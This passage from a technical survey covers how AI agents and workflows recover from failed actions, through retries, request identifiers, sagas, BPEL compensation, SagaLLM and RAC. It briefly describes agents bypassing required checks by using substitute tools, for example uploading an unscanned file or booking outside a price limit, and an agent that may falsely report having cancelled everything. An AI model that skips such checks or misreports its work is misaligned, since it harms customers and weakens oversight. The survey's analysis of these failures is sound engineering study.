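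Repeating a step that has already succeeded is harder. Hamadi and Benatallah's "Redo" policy freezes any later steps that are running, repeats the finished step and then resumes. It assumes that no completed later step depends on the old result, which can easily be false. In their own example, the customer changes the flight date after the hotel booking is complete, which would normally mean changing the hotel dates too.

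### Timeouts and request identifiers

Suppose the agent sends a $600 payment to the airline and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the airline may have charged the card but its reply got lost, or the airline may still be processing the payment. The timeout looks the same in all three cases, but a second payment is correct only if the first request never arrived.

*Nexus* (2026), a company's description of its agent platform, explains that a crash on the agent's own side creates the same uncertainty. If the platform crashes after an outside action but before recording it, the saved progress does not show whether the action took place. Nexus keeps a journal of operations and reuses recorded results after a crash. In the company's tests, this cut duplicate writes from six per interrupted task to none and added about 0.9 seconds to a normal run. If the outcome is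 still uncertain from the journal, the platform does not repeat the action automatically. Duplicates can also arise when a developer deliberately restarts an agent from an earlier saved state.

Some actions are safe to repeat because they are idempotent, which means that they have the same effect whether they are carried out once or several times. Setting the seat to 14C is idempotent, but charging $600 is not. A request identifier can make the charge idempotent as well:

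1. Before the first attempt, the client's software creates a unique identifier and saves it.
2. It sends the identifier along with the payment request.
3. The airline's server looks the identifier up. If it is new, the server charges the card and stores the result under that identifier.
4. After a timeout, the client sends the same request with the same identifier.
5. The server finds the stored result and returns it without charging the card again.

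The server has to record the identifier and the charge in one transaction. Otherwise a crash between the two writes would bring back the original problem.

All of this works if ordinary code makes the second attempt. If the timeout goes back to the model instead, the model makes a new call, and the software has to determine whether it repeats the first. If the software generates a random identifier for every call, the two identifiers differ and the customer pays twice. Computing the identifier from the arguments prevents this only when the arguments are identical. If the payment note changes from "Lisbon flight" to "Flight to Lisbon", the identifiers differ and the customer still pays twice.

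Agents rarely repeat a tool call exactly. In Kraishan's experiment, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the kind of fault, but with identical arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8% of cases. Some of the changes to the arguments were sensible corrections, such as a new parameter name. Even so, an identifier based on all the arguments would miss most repetitions.

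The hotel's server can also mistake a new booking for a retry. If two colleagues need identical rooms for the same nights, it may return the first confirmation again instead of making the second booking.

The identifier therefore has to stand for the purpose of the action, such as "the car for trip 4711". This is easy in a workflow, because each step of each case already has its own place in the model. For an agent, developers can partly achieve this by computing the identifier only from fields that should not vary, such as the booking reference and the amount, and leaving out free text. They can also check for an existing payment before sending a new one, though this check can miss a payment that the airline is still processing.

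### The Agent Mesh study

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 recorded incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one incident, an agent that checked other agents' work made the same call 54 times in eleven minutes, succeeding each time, until a person stopped the run.

The platform had several error-based safeguards, but none could react because no attempts had failed. They included a retry limit, which counts failed attempts, and a circuit breaker, which blocks calls to a service when too many fail. The platform also limited the total number of steps, but it set that limit according to the size of the job, which left plenty of room for a loop.

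These safeguards come from web services, where a request is either safe to repeat or carries an identifier from the developer, a slow response suggests a failure, and an abandoned request costs nothing. Shaikh and colleagues found that none of these three assumptions holds for agents. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, so the developer has no place in the code to attach an identifier to each one. Abandoned work also costs money because it has already used paid model calls.

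The platform now stops an agent that is no longer making progress. It does so after four identical calls, a limit that would have ended the 54-call loop within about a minute. It also stops an agent after four turns in which the agent learns nothing new and changes nothing, which can catch loops where the wording varies. The software compares the content of files, not just their names, so rereading a file counts as progress if the file has changed.

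Progress is hard to measure, however. An earlier detector compared the problems reported in successive repair rounds, but for one class of failure it compared only the name of the failed check. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the detector stopped every such repair in the third round. As a result, one run fell from six working components to three. The leading component had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, both of which needed only one missing dictionary key.

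In other incidents, retrying could not have succeeded. In one, an event log lay outside the area that the platform cleaned between attempts, and it collected 21 events over six attempts. A test then failed on correct code because it read events from earlier attempts. In twelve incidents, the platform's own checks blocked correct work. The longest took 107 turns without an accepted change, because the platform had misdiagnosed the fault and barred the agent from reading the file that contained it. A faulty check looks to the agent like an error in its own code, so it keeps trying to fix code that is already correct.

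After the changes, the detector let a replay of the improving repair continue and still stopped a stuck repair. A new rule gives an agent access to a blocked file after two refusals. In one run, it gave access to five files, including one that had caused the platform to lose a component the day before. In one type of incident, the platform reopened two components for repair, down from five. Testing the finished application as a whole found three faults that all earlier checks had missed.

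The study cannot show how much the remedies help in general, because Shaikh and colleagues built the platform and diagnosed its failures themselves, they had no comparison group, and the platform was changing in other ways at the same time. They also have not yet built the component most relevant to duplicate payments, a ledger that would detect when a retried task is about to repeat an effect. The evidence for what caused the incidents is stronger than the evidence for the remedies, because in most cases the team could undo the fix and reproduce the failure.

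### Substitute tools

If retrying fails, another tool or supplier may be able to do the job. Hamadi and Benatallah defined two policies for this. "AlternativeProvider" gives the same task to another supplier, such as a second car company, and "AlternativeTask" replaces the task, so a customer might take a train instead. The designer names the substitute in advance in both policies, whereas an agent can search for one.

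Agents have not been very good at finding another route when a tool fails. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with more than 4,000 functions, some of which became unavailable during the task. Every task could still be solved another way, but the agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans. In Kraishan's newer experiment, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced the share of runs with the expected end state, from 63.3% to 39.9%. Agents noticed the missing tool 91.2% of the time but often did not find a way around it.

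Agents complete more workflows when a warning about a fault also lists other tools that might do the same job. On 80 difficult workflows, warnings of this kind from Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitors raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools, while more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. Training may achieve more. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a project that trained agents on examples of failed calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Its tests covered errors that the tools reported, which are easier to notice than unreported ones.

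A substitute tool or action can reach the goal and still be unacceptable because it skips a required check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that should scan a file and check its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the file unscanned. A test that checks only whether the file was uploaded would pass both. Similarly, an agent that cannot reach the company's travel tool might book on a public website that does not enforce the company's price limit. A list of approved substitutes should therefore contain only tools that apply the same checks as the original.

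Switching suppliers after a timeout also risks a double booking. Request identifiers don't prevent this, because the second car company has no record of the request to the first. If the first booking went through after all, the customer has two cars booked, and one of them needs cancelling.

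## Compensation in workflows planned in advance

Cancelling the spare car is a simple case of compensation. If a process fails after completing several steps, the software needs rules for which steps to compensate, in what order, and what to do if a cancellation also fails. In a fixed workflow, the designer can set all these rules before the first case runs.

### The saga and its guarantee

In the notation of Garcia-Molina and Salem, a saga has the steps T1, T2, …, Tn, and every step Ti except the last has a compensation Ci. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

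- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, for some j smaller than n

The last step needs no compensation because the saga is over once it commits. The step that fails needs none either, since an aborted transaction has no effects. If T1 books the hotel, T2 the flight and T3 the car, and no car is available, the sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. If the car booking times out instead, it may have gone through, so T3 can't be assumed to have had no effects.

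Compensations run in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of an online bookshop cancelling an order. It makes no sense to add the books back to the stock before someone has unpacked them.

As each step commits, the software records which program compensates for it and with which arguments, such as a booking number. After a crash, it can use this record to finish the job. The database doesn't have to support sagas, since a separate program can keep the record and start the steps.

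*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) restates the saga as rules about which events may or must follow others. For example, C2 cannot begin until T2 has committed, and if the saga then aborts, C2 must commit. Small changes to these rules produce other kinds of transaction, including one in which only the "vital" steps have to succeed. A customer willing to take a taxi could mark the flight and hotel as vital and the car as optional, so that a failed car booking would not cancel the flight or hotel.

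### Save points and failed compensations

Undoing everything is wasteful if a brief crash interrupted the saga, so Garcia-Molina and Salem let programmers set save points within it. A save point stores the program's own working data. After a crash, the system compensates only for the steps since the latest save point, then resumes from there. Suppose there is a save point after the hotel booking, and the system crashes while booking the car. It aborts the car booking, cancels the flight, and resumes by booking the flight again. The full sequence is T1, T2, C2, T2, T3.

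If the system sets a save point before every step, it only has to abort and repeat the interrupted step, and the programmer does not need to write any compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this pure forward recovery. It suits tasks that always succeed eventually, such as adding interest to bank accounts, but not tasks that may be impossible to complete, such as reserving a car when none are left.

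The guarantee also depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. A crash partway through one is a minor problem because the system can run the compensation again. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) require a compensation to finish once it has begun. Users cannot abort it, and the database may not abort it to break a deadlock.

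A bug is worse, since the compensation will fail in the same way each time. The saga can then neither finish nor abort. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that either the programmer supplies a second version of the code in advance, to run if the first fails, or a person repairs the faulty code and lets the system continue. They concede that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical, because a stuck saga holds no locks, so other work can go on. For the trip, though, delay matters more than locks. If the programmer takes two days to find the bug, the hotel's deadline for free cancellation may pass.

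Later theory has done little to address this problem. Colombo and Pace found that all the formal accounts of correctness they reviewed assume that compensations succeed. In their bookshop example, a failed compensation goes to a human operator.

### What undoing the trip costs

Suppose the customer starts with $2,000, the airline charges $120 to cancel and the hotel charges $100.

| Step | Change | Customer's balance |
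|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $2,000 |
| T1: book the hotel | −$450 | $1,550 |
| T2: book the flight | −$600 | $950 |
| T3: book the car (fails) | $0 | $950 |
| C2: cancel the flight | +$480 | $1,430 |
| C1: cancel the hotel | +$350 | $1,780 |

The saga's guarantee holds, but the customer has no trip and $220 less than before. The airline and the hotel also each have a record of a booking and a cancellation. A strict rollback would leave no trace of either. Compensation leaves a trace even when it is free. Colombo and Pace point out that if a bank reverses a transfer without charge, the account still differs from one that was never involved.

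Restoring the old data would often be a mistake. Suppose the flight had 80 reservations before T2 and 81 after it, and five more people have booked since. C2 has to subtract one from the current count of 86. Writing back the old value of 80 would also remove the five later reservations from the count.

Which end states are acceptable depends on policy. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer returning goods to a shop, which may offer a refund or only store credit. The sale may also have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and someone has to decide whether to reverse those too. For some steps, even the best available compensation does little. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, a client who cancels after the parcel has left receives an apology as compensation.

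The order of the steps also affects what the customer pays. If the car company allows free cancellation, booking the car first would have cost this customer nothing, because the process would have stopped before paying for anything else. A workflow designer can work out the order once and use it for every trip.

### What others do in the meantime

Sagas lack isolation because each step commits separately, so other people can act on a booking before the saga cancels it. Suppose T1 books the last room in a hotel. Another traveller finds the hotel full and books a more expensive one across the street. By the time C1 cancels the first booking, the other traveller has already paid, and the first hotel may not find another guest.

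Money can likewise be passed on before a transfer is compensated. In an example from Colombo and Pace, one transfer pays €100 into an account and a second pays €90 out of it to someone else. If the account was initially empty, the second transfer depends on the first. Taking back the €100 as compensation would then leave the account €90 overdrawn, if the bank allows it.

Within a single transaction system, the system would make the second transfer wait for a lock or abort it along with the first. Each abort can force others, an effect called cascading aborts. A saga can do neither, because it releases its locks after each step and cannot abort the traveller's booking at the other hotel.

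A partial remedy is to get a commitment from the supplier before relying on it. *Isolation Support for Service-based Applications* (Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues, 2006) describes a version called "Promises", in which a client asks a service to promise that some condition will hold and then acts on that promise. For instance, a travel agency could get the car company to promise to keep one car available until six o'clock, and buy the flight before then. Other customers could still rent the remaining cars, which a lock on the whole fleet would prevent.

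Provisional bookings work in a similar way. Colombo and Pace describe a use of StAC, a language for business transactions, in which each provisional booking has one action to confirm it and another to cancel it. The software collects the confirmations and cancellations separately. If all the bookings succeed, it runs the confirmations. Otherwise, it runs the cancellations. If the suppliers had offered free provisional bookings, the customer would not have lost the $220.

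### When compensation is sound

Korth and colleagues worked out when a compensation leaves other people's work unaffected. They write T for the original transaction, CT for its compensation, and dep(T) for the dependent transactions, those that read data T had changed. A history is the sequence of operations that actually ran, and it maps a starting database state S to a final state.

Let X be the history of T, dep(T) and CT, and let Y be some history of dep(T) alone. The compensation is sound if

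**X(S) = Y(S)**

In other words, the database ends in a state it could have reached if the dependent transactions had run without T and CT. Those transactions may behave differently in Y because they see different data, as long as the final state matches.

One way to ensure soundness is to use operations that commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Suppose a counter starts at 10. T adds 2, another transaction adds 5, and CT subtracts 2, which gives 15. The counter would also end at 15 if only the other transaction had run. Because the addition and subtraction commute, CT could run directly after T without changing the result, and the two would cancel out.

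This argument fails if the other transaction makes a decision based on the counter, as another of their examples shows. A flight has 95 of its 100 seats reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. T reserves the last five seats. The system then rejects someone else's request for three seats, which raises the count of rejections to 11. CT then releases T's five seats.

| | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
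|---|---|---|
| With T and its compensation | 95 | 11 |
| Without either | 98 | 10 |

The compensation is not sound, but Korth and colleagues regard the result as "intuitively acceptable". The airline might agree, since its records are consistent and it can still sell the seats, but the group of three might not. Prices cause a similar problem. If fares rise as a flight fills up, T2 may have made the next customer's ticket more expensive, and C2 gives back the seat without refunding the difference.

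Because few real cases meet the strict condition, Korth and colleagues also define a weaker one, in which the two final states need only have a chosen relation to each other rather than be equal. One useful relation requires any important rule that holds in Y(S) to hold in X(S) too. In the airline example, the rule that reservations must not exceed seats holds in both states.

They also set three requirements for compensations. If no other transaction has read T's changes, CT must simply undo them. Other transactions must see the database either as it was before CT or as it is after CT. If a rule held before T ran, and the dependent transactions also ensure that it holds, CT must not break it.

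Even the weaker condition is hard to guarantee. The proofs hold only if the dependent programs meet certain restrictions, such as not branching on stored values, and Korth and colleagues admit that many practical programs do not meet them. They advise releasing uncommitted data only to programs that do and making the rest wait, but a travel agency cannot impose this rule on an airline's other customers.

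### From sagas to workflow systems

The basic saga is a straight line of steps, but workflows can branch, run steps in parallel and contain smaller processes. In 1995 Frank Leymann, then at IBM, proposed compensation spheres for such processes. The designer marks a group of steps that should either all succeed or all be compensated. If a step in the group fails, the engine compensates only work inside the sphere. It can run the compensation of each completed step in reverse order, or a single compensation that the designer has written for the whole group. The second option suits a flight and hotel bought as a package, which the agency can cancel in one call for one fee. After compensation, the process can try the group again or take another path.

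Eder and Liebhart's 1998 design combines automatic compensation with alternative paths and lets a person intervene when neither is enough. They wanted the designer to have little extra work, both in drawing the process and in running it.

*Exception Handling in Workflow Management Systems* (Claus Hagen and Gustavo Alonso, 2000) combines exception handlers from programming languages with atomicity from databases. When the car booking fails, a handler first tries to repair the problem, perhaps by finding another supplier. If it cannot, the system undoes the surrounding group of steps. This keeps the recovery code separate from the normal process, and a failure does not automatically lead to cancellations.

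They also contributed a way to check a process definition before anyone runs it. The designer states how each step can fail and whether the system can compensate for the step or retry it until it succeeds. The check then looks for paths on which the process could get stuck half-finished. For example, a process could get stuck if it books a non-refundable flight and then tries to book a car, which might fail. The flight booking is a pivot, a step after which the process has to be completed.

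### Scopes and handlers in BPEL

Many of these ideas reached industry through the Business Process Execution Language (BPEL), which Leymann co-authored. BPEL combines web services into larger processes. *The Influence of an External Transaction on a BPEL Scope* (Kopp, Mietzner and Leymann, 2009) notes that such a process may run for years.

A BPEL designer groups activities into scopes, which can contain other scopes. Each scope can have fault handlers and a compensation handler. As The Register (2007) explains in an introduction for developers, a fault handler can respond to one kind of fault or catch any that a more specific handler has not caught. Compensation is a separate matter, because it concerns work that succeeded. If the trip is a scope that contains one scope for each booking, it runs as follows:

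1. The hotel scope completes, and the engine installs its compensation handler, which means that the handler is now available for use.
2. The flight scope completes, and the engine installs its handler too.
3. The car scope fails and raises a fault.
4. The fault handler of the trip scope decides what to do. It might book a train and leave the other bookings alone.
5. If it calls for compensation instead, the engine cancels the flight and then the hotel.

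A scope that fails halfway never has its compensation handler installed. If the flight scope charges the customer's card but fails to issue a ticket, its fault handler has to arrange the refund. Designers who write only the compensation handler will miss this case.

In a message to the committee that maintained the BPEL standard, a member complained that the "compensate" command had two very different meanings (OASIS, 2005). It could start the default compensation of everything inside a scope, or it could call the handler of one particular scope. The final version of BPEL 2.0 has a separate command for each.

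Parallel steps make the order of compensation less obvious. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the software reduces the stock, then packs the books and charges the client at the same time, and finally arranges a courier. If the courier booking fails, the software can unpack the books and refund the client in parallel before restoring the stock. If the charge fails, the right response depends on whether the packing has finished. Colombo and Pace found four policies in the literature: strict reverse order, everything in parallel, a mirror image of the original steps, and an order that the programmer chooses. They found no general preference among these. According to a discussion on the OASIS list, BPEL's default order is consistent with the reverse of the order in which the scopes completed.

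The engine can handle such cases because it collects compensations while the process runs, so its list contains only completed steps. Agent systems built on sagas depend on the same property.

### The case against relying on compensation

In *Compensation is not enough*, Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues (2003) considered what happens when a long-running deal between two companies is cancelled because the customer changes their mind or a failure makes it impossible to continue. Working from a realistic purchasing process, they listed what a good cancellation mechanism must do and concluded that the standard combination of fault handlers and compensation was inadequate.

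Colombo and Pace (2012), in *Separating Compensation Concerns and Programming them with Compensating Automata*, set out an adapted version of the case. A merchant sends a quote, receives an order and reserves the goods. Payment and delivery then run in parallel. The process can depart from this plan in nine ways, and Colombo and Pace argue that fewer than half of them call for compensation:

| What happens | What the merchant's system should do | Compensation? |
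|---|---|---|
| The customer cancels before the merchant reserves the goods | Stop | No |
| The customer cancels after the merchant has arranged transport, but before any invoice or shipment | Undo the completed steps in reverse order | Yes |
| The customer cancels after shipment | Bring the goods back and inspect them, and charge extra if the return fails | Yes |
| The cancellation incurs a delivery fee | Send an invoice for the fee, or deduct it from the refund if the customer has paid | Yes |
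| The merchant needs time to accept or reject a cancellation | Pause the process | No |
| A transport company cannot deliver | Use another company | No |
| The network fails during payment | Retry until the payment succeeds | No |
| The goods go to the wrong address | Bring them back, correct the address and send them again | Partly |
| Some goods are out of stock | Ship and invoice the available goods now and the rest later | No |

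Only the second row looks like an ordinary saga. In the third row, the right compensation changes as the process advances. The merchant can cancel the truck until it leaves, but after that needs a return shipment. In the fourth row, the refund depends on what has happened in the delivery branch, which runs separately from the payment. A compensation attached only to the payment step has no access to that information.

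Greenfield, Kuo and colleagues later summed up the objection to sagas in *Consistency for Web Services Applications*. After a problem, a business may prefer to deal with it and carry on rather than return to where it started. If a taxi from the airport costs $90, the stranded traveller is much better off going without the car than paying $220 to cancel everything.

One reply is that the critics expected too much of compensation. In their survey, Colombo and Pace define it strictly as the logical reverse of a completed activity and contrast it with "reparation". A successful reparation leaves the system in a state equivalent to the one it would have reached if the failed step had worked, whereas compensation returns it to a state equivalent to the one before the compensated step. Finding another transport company or delivering an order in two parts is a reparation. A designer can write reparations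 as ordinary branches and loops, and use compensation for the rest.

That advice is sensible but answers only part of the objection, because *Compensation is not enough* criticised fault handlers and compensation together. Moving five of the nine cases into ordinary code does not help with the cancelled shipment or the fee that depends on another branch. Colombo and Pace acknowledge in the survey that compensation sometimes offers no elegant solution, and possibly no solution at all.

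Their 2012 report goes further and takes compensation out of the main process. A separate compensation manager monitors the system and updates its list of compensations. When the goods leave the warehouse, for example, it replaces "cancel the transport" with "return the goods". Before refunding the customer, it waits for confirmation of whether cancelling the transport has incurred a fee. A compensation can also have its own compensation. If the returned goods fail inspection, for instance, the manager charges the customer. In their earlier survey, Colombo and Pace had doubted that real processes often need to compensate for compensations.

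This answer is better because it handles the difficult rows of the table. However, the design is worked out for only one example, and someone has to write every replacement rule in advance.

As an alternative to improving compensation, Greenfield and his co-authors tried in their later paper to prove, before a process runs, that both companies will always agree on how it ended. The designer writes a contract for each company's software that states which messages it may send or receive, and when. A program called a model checker then examines every sequence of messages that the two contracts allow. It checks that the process ends, that no message remains unread, and that the final states match. In one typical error, the customer sends a payment on time, but it reaches the merchant late. The merchant then demands a late fee, but the customer's software has already finished and will never read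 the demand.

Greenfield and colleagues found error-free contracts harder to write than expected, even for a simple purchase between two companies. Cancellation was particularly tedious because a customer may cancel at any time after asking for a quote. The merchant's contract therefore has to allow for a cancellation after every later message, and the permitted response depends on whether the order has already arrived.

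## Compensation when an agent chooses its steps as it goes

The designers of sagas and BPEL processes knew the steps before the first case ran. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the matching sequence of cancellations in advance.

Designers can still list the tools in advance and look for a compensation for each one. After a failure, the system has to work out which compensations to run, in what order and with which booking numbers. One approach has a language model write a complete plan, including the compensations, before it books anything. Another lets the agent act freely, logs its tool calls and derives the cancellations from the log.

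### Recovery in earlier software agents

Software agents of the early 2000s already had this problem. They often pursued goals by choosing among plans that a developer had written, so their exact path was unknown in advance. According to Perera and colleagues, Amy Unruh and colleagues argued in 2005 that many such systems could not achieve strictly consistent recovery and should aim for an acceptable state instead. An agent that ran into an error used retries and compensation. If these failed, it passed the problem to another agent in the chain of delegation.

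Unruh's group described a compensation as a goal rather than a fixed action. For a hotel booking, the goal might be that the customer no longer owes anything for the room. The agent would decide how to achieve this when the failure occurred, perhaps by cancelling the booking or transferring it to another guest. The developer therefore did not have to foresee the situation in which the compensation would run.

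The agent still had to know what it had done, and Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2009), in *Building more robust multi-agent systems using a log-based approach*, argued that this requires a log of its execution. With a log, an agent could repair goals it had already completed as well as the one it was pursuing. The infrastructure provided default problem handling, which developers could refine with domain knowledge. Wang, Unruh and Ramamohanarao (2007), in *ARTS*, gave each task its own compensation plans, so an agent could repair one task inside a larger one.

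Perera and colleagues say that their system and its main rival both build on the principles of the 2005 paper, but they object that the paper left developers to write most of the recovery logic. Language models can now write some of that logic, though not always correctly.

### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, have the model make its choices before the first booking. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000:

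1. The model proposes several itineraries. The customer asks for changes and picks one.
2. The software turns the itinerary into a saga with five steps: the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. It pairs each booking with a cancellation.
3. Specialised agents make the bookings, and the software checks each result.
4. If a booking fails, the software runs the cancellations in reverse order. If there is no train, for example, it cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight.
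5. The model revises the affected part of the itinerary, and the customer approves the new version before any more bookings.

The software also keeps a graph of the dependencies between steps to work out which compensations a failure requires. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and the model's reasons, because a cancellation may run long after the booking, when the confirmation number and cancellation deadline are far back in the conversation and the model may fail to retrieve them.

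Chang and Geng use separate validation agents, each with only a short text to read, because they do not trust a model to check its own work. Some checks apply to a single agent's output, such as whether the hotel nights cover the whole stay, and others compare the work of several agents, such as whether the train leaves after the flight lands. A serious error triggers compensation, while the software tries to correct a minor one, such as a missing detail, without repeating the step.

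The result is a workflow by Anthropic's definition, even though a model wrote it. This solves the pairing problem unless something happens that the plan does not cover, in which case the model has to write another plan.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, their own planning benchmark, and compared it with four language models working alone. In one problem, a family must have Thanksgiving dinner ready by 6:00, and someone must stay home while the oven is on. When a relative's flight was three hours late, Claude 3.7 made a new schedule that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30.

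In another problem, friends have to reach a wedding by three o'clock, but at one o'clock an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded by sending a driver from the wedding venue to the airport, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM treats past actions as fixed and adjusts only what remains. Its rule for a delayed journey is:

**new travel time = time already travelled + delay factor × remaining time**

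If the driver left the airport at 12:50 for a 40-minute drive, 10 minutes have passed by 1:00 and 30 remain. The new total is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes, so the car arrives at 2:30. If the car had already passed the accident, the remaining time would not change.

This evaluation provides little evidence about compensation. Chang and Geng discuss individual schedules and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but GPT-o1's schedule also got everyone to the wedding on time. More importantly, changing the time of a drive or a dinner does not undo anything already paid for. The examples support keeping a record of past events and checking the constraints separately, but they do not test the cancellations in the travel example.

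### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC (Robust Agent Compensation), which Perera and colleagues presented in May 2026, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and handles recovery in separate software. One of its authors is Frank Leymann, who proposed compensation spheres for workflows in 1995. RAC connects to the points where an agent framework makes tool calls and reports errors, so developers can usually add it without changing the agent's own code. It works as follows:

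1. Before each tool call, RAC writes the tool's name and arguments to a log and marks the call as pending. Afterwards, it adds the result and marks the call as completed, or marks it as failed.
2. If a call fails, RAC uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the error is temporary. If so, it retries the call, waiting between attempts.
3. If retrying does not help, RAC asks a language model for an alternative tool call and runs it.
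4. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls.
5. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the compensations to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

RAC goes through the log from the latest call to the earliest. A call can only use results that already existed, so this order undoes dependent steps before the steps they depend on. In the earlier example, RAC would cancel the airport hotel before the midnight flight, and it wouldn't need the agent's reason for choosing that hotel.

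To cancel the flight, RAC needs the name of the cancellation tool and the source of that tool's inputs. The developer can declare both when setting up the agent, for example by pairing `book_flight` with `cancel_flight` and stating that the cancellation needs the confirmation reference from the booking's result.

The tool's maker can also declare the pair once for everyone. Many agents discover their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format in which a server describes the tools it offers. Perera and colleagues add a field called `x-compensation-tool` to this description. Its value for `book_flight` is `cancel_flight`, which must be a tool on the same server. The field does not specify where to find the cancellation's inputs, so a language model has to pick them out of the log. If nobody has declared a pair, the model guesses the pair too. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery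 to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, a later article from WSO2, the company behind most of the work, recommends declaring the pairs through MCP and letting a model find the inputs.

A single tool name cannot specify every compensation a workflow designer might want. In Colombo and Pace's purchasing example, the right compensation changes from cancelling the transport to returning the goods once the truck has left. With RAC, the cancelling tool would have to handle both cases.

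The summary in the last step spares the agent some difficult reasoning. Perera and colleagues describe a process in which one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and another then charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change and records this in the context, so the second agent can see that there is nothing to charge for. Without RAC, the second agent would have to work this out from a long record of errors and retries.

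### The comparison with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared four set-ups, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash: a plain agent, the same agent with a prompt that explained how to recover from failures, SagaLLM, and the plain agent with RAC. In most tests, RAC had no declared pairs and relied on the model's guesses. One set of tests used tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark that Advani also examined:

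| Measure | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Success, retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Success, telecom | 45% | – | 100% | 99% |
| Task completed, telecom | 1% | – | 2% | 99% |

A run could count as a success if the agent finished the task or if it gave up without leaving side effects, so SagaLLM got a perfect score in telecom despite completing only 2% of the tasks. RAC completed nearly all of them, but used 176,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with SagaLLM's 100,000. According to its own logs, RAC completed 81% of the airline tasks and 89% of the retail tasks. There are no comparable figures for the other set-ups.

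The next tests used five REALM-Bench problems whose prompts described the possible failures, and nearly every run succeeded. SagaLLM used far more tokens and time than RAC because its planner tried to prepare for all the failures. On the Thanksgiving dinner problem, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and took almost ten minutes, while RAC used 9,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. RAC's success rate on this problem is uncertain because the paper reports three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

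Real instructions seldom list everything that can go wrong, so Perera and colleagues added three problems with unannounced failures. In two of them, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either temporarily or permanently. In the third, it books flights for three people one by one, and the last booking always fails. The agent then has to cancel the first two. They later repeated the tests with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table shows the number of successful runs out of three:

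| Problem | Model | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

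With Gemini, RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs and SagaLLM in four. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. SagaLLM often failed because it reached the limit on tokens or planning rounds. Without these limits, it went through ten rounds on the permanent breakdown, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up.

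The totals are weaker evidence about compensation than they appear, because only the group booking required the agent to undo anything. RAC succeeded on that task in two of three runs with one model and in none with the other. An agent can solve the temporary breakdown by retrying, and on the permanent breakdown RAC succeeded all three times with Gemini without running any compensation.

Even the successful runs may have been wasteful. The group booking needs two cancellations, but Perera and colleagues report 15 for RAC, apparently as an average per run, and do not explain why. The agent may have kept rebooking the first two flights after RAC cancelled them. At $120 per cancellation, as in the earlier trip example, 15 cancellations would cost $1,800.

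The rerun also weakens the case for RAC over a good prompt. With GPT-5.4, the prompted agent matched RAC on all three added problems. On three other problems in the rerun, RAC succeeded in all nine runs and the prompted agent in seven. Perera and colleagues attribute the stronger model's worse results on some problems, including the group booking, to hallucinations. RAC is meant to protect against these, but in this configuration it also relies on the model for substitutes and compensation pairs. They did not report a group-booking test with declared pairs, which could have shown whether the model's bad guesses caused the worse result.

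The comparison with SagaLLM has further weaknesses. The published SagaLLM code did not run properly, and Chang and Geng did not reply to a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired the code and rewrote some of the prompts. They published the modified code so others can check it, but a version repaired by Chang and Geng might have performed better. Three of the four RAC authors work at WSO2, a software vendor.

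### When no compensation is known

If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Suppose the customer from the earlier example has $950 left after paying for the hotel and the flight. The hotel accepts cancellations only by phone, so it offers no cancellation tool. When the car booking fails, RAC cancels the flight and gets $480 back. It finds no compensation for the hotel, so it continues without cancelling that booking.

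The customer now has $1,430 and a room in a city they have no flight to. If someone had phoned the hotel, the customer would have $1,780. The rollback contains no error, so the agent may well report that it has cancelled everything, and nobody will call the hotel before the deadline. If the agent then starts again, it may book a second room.

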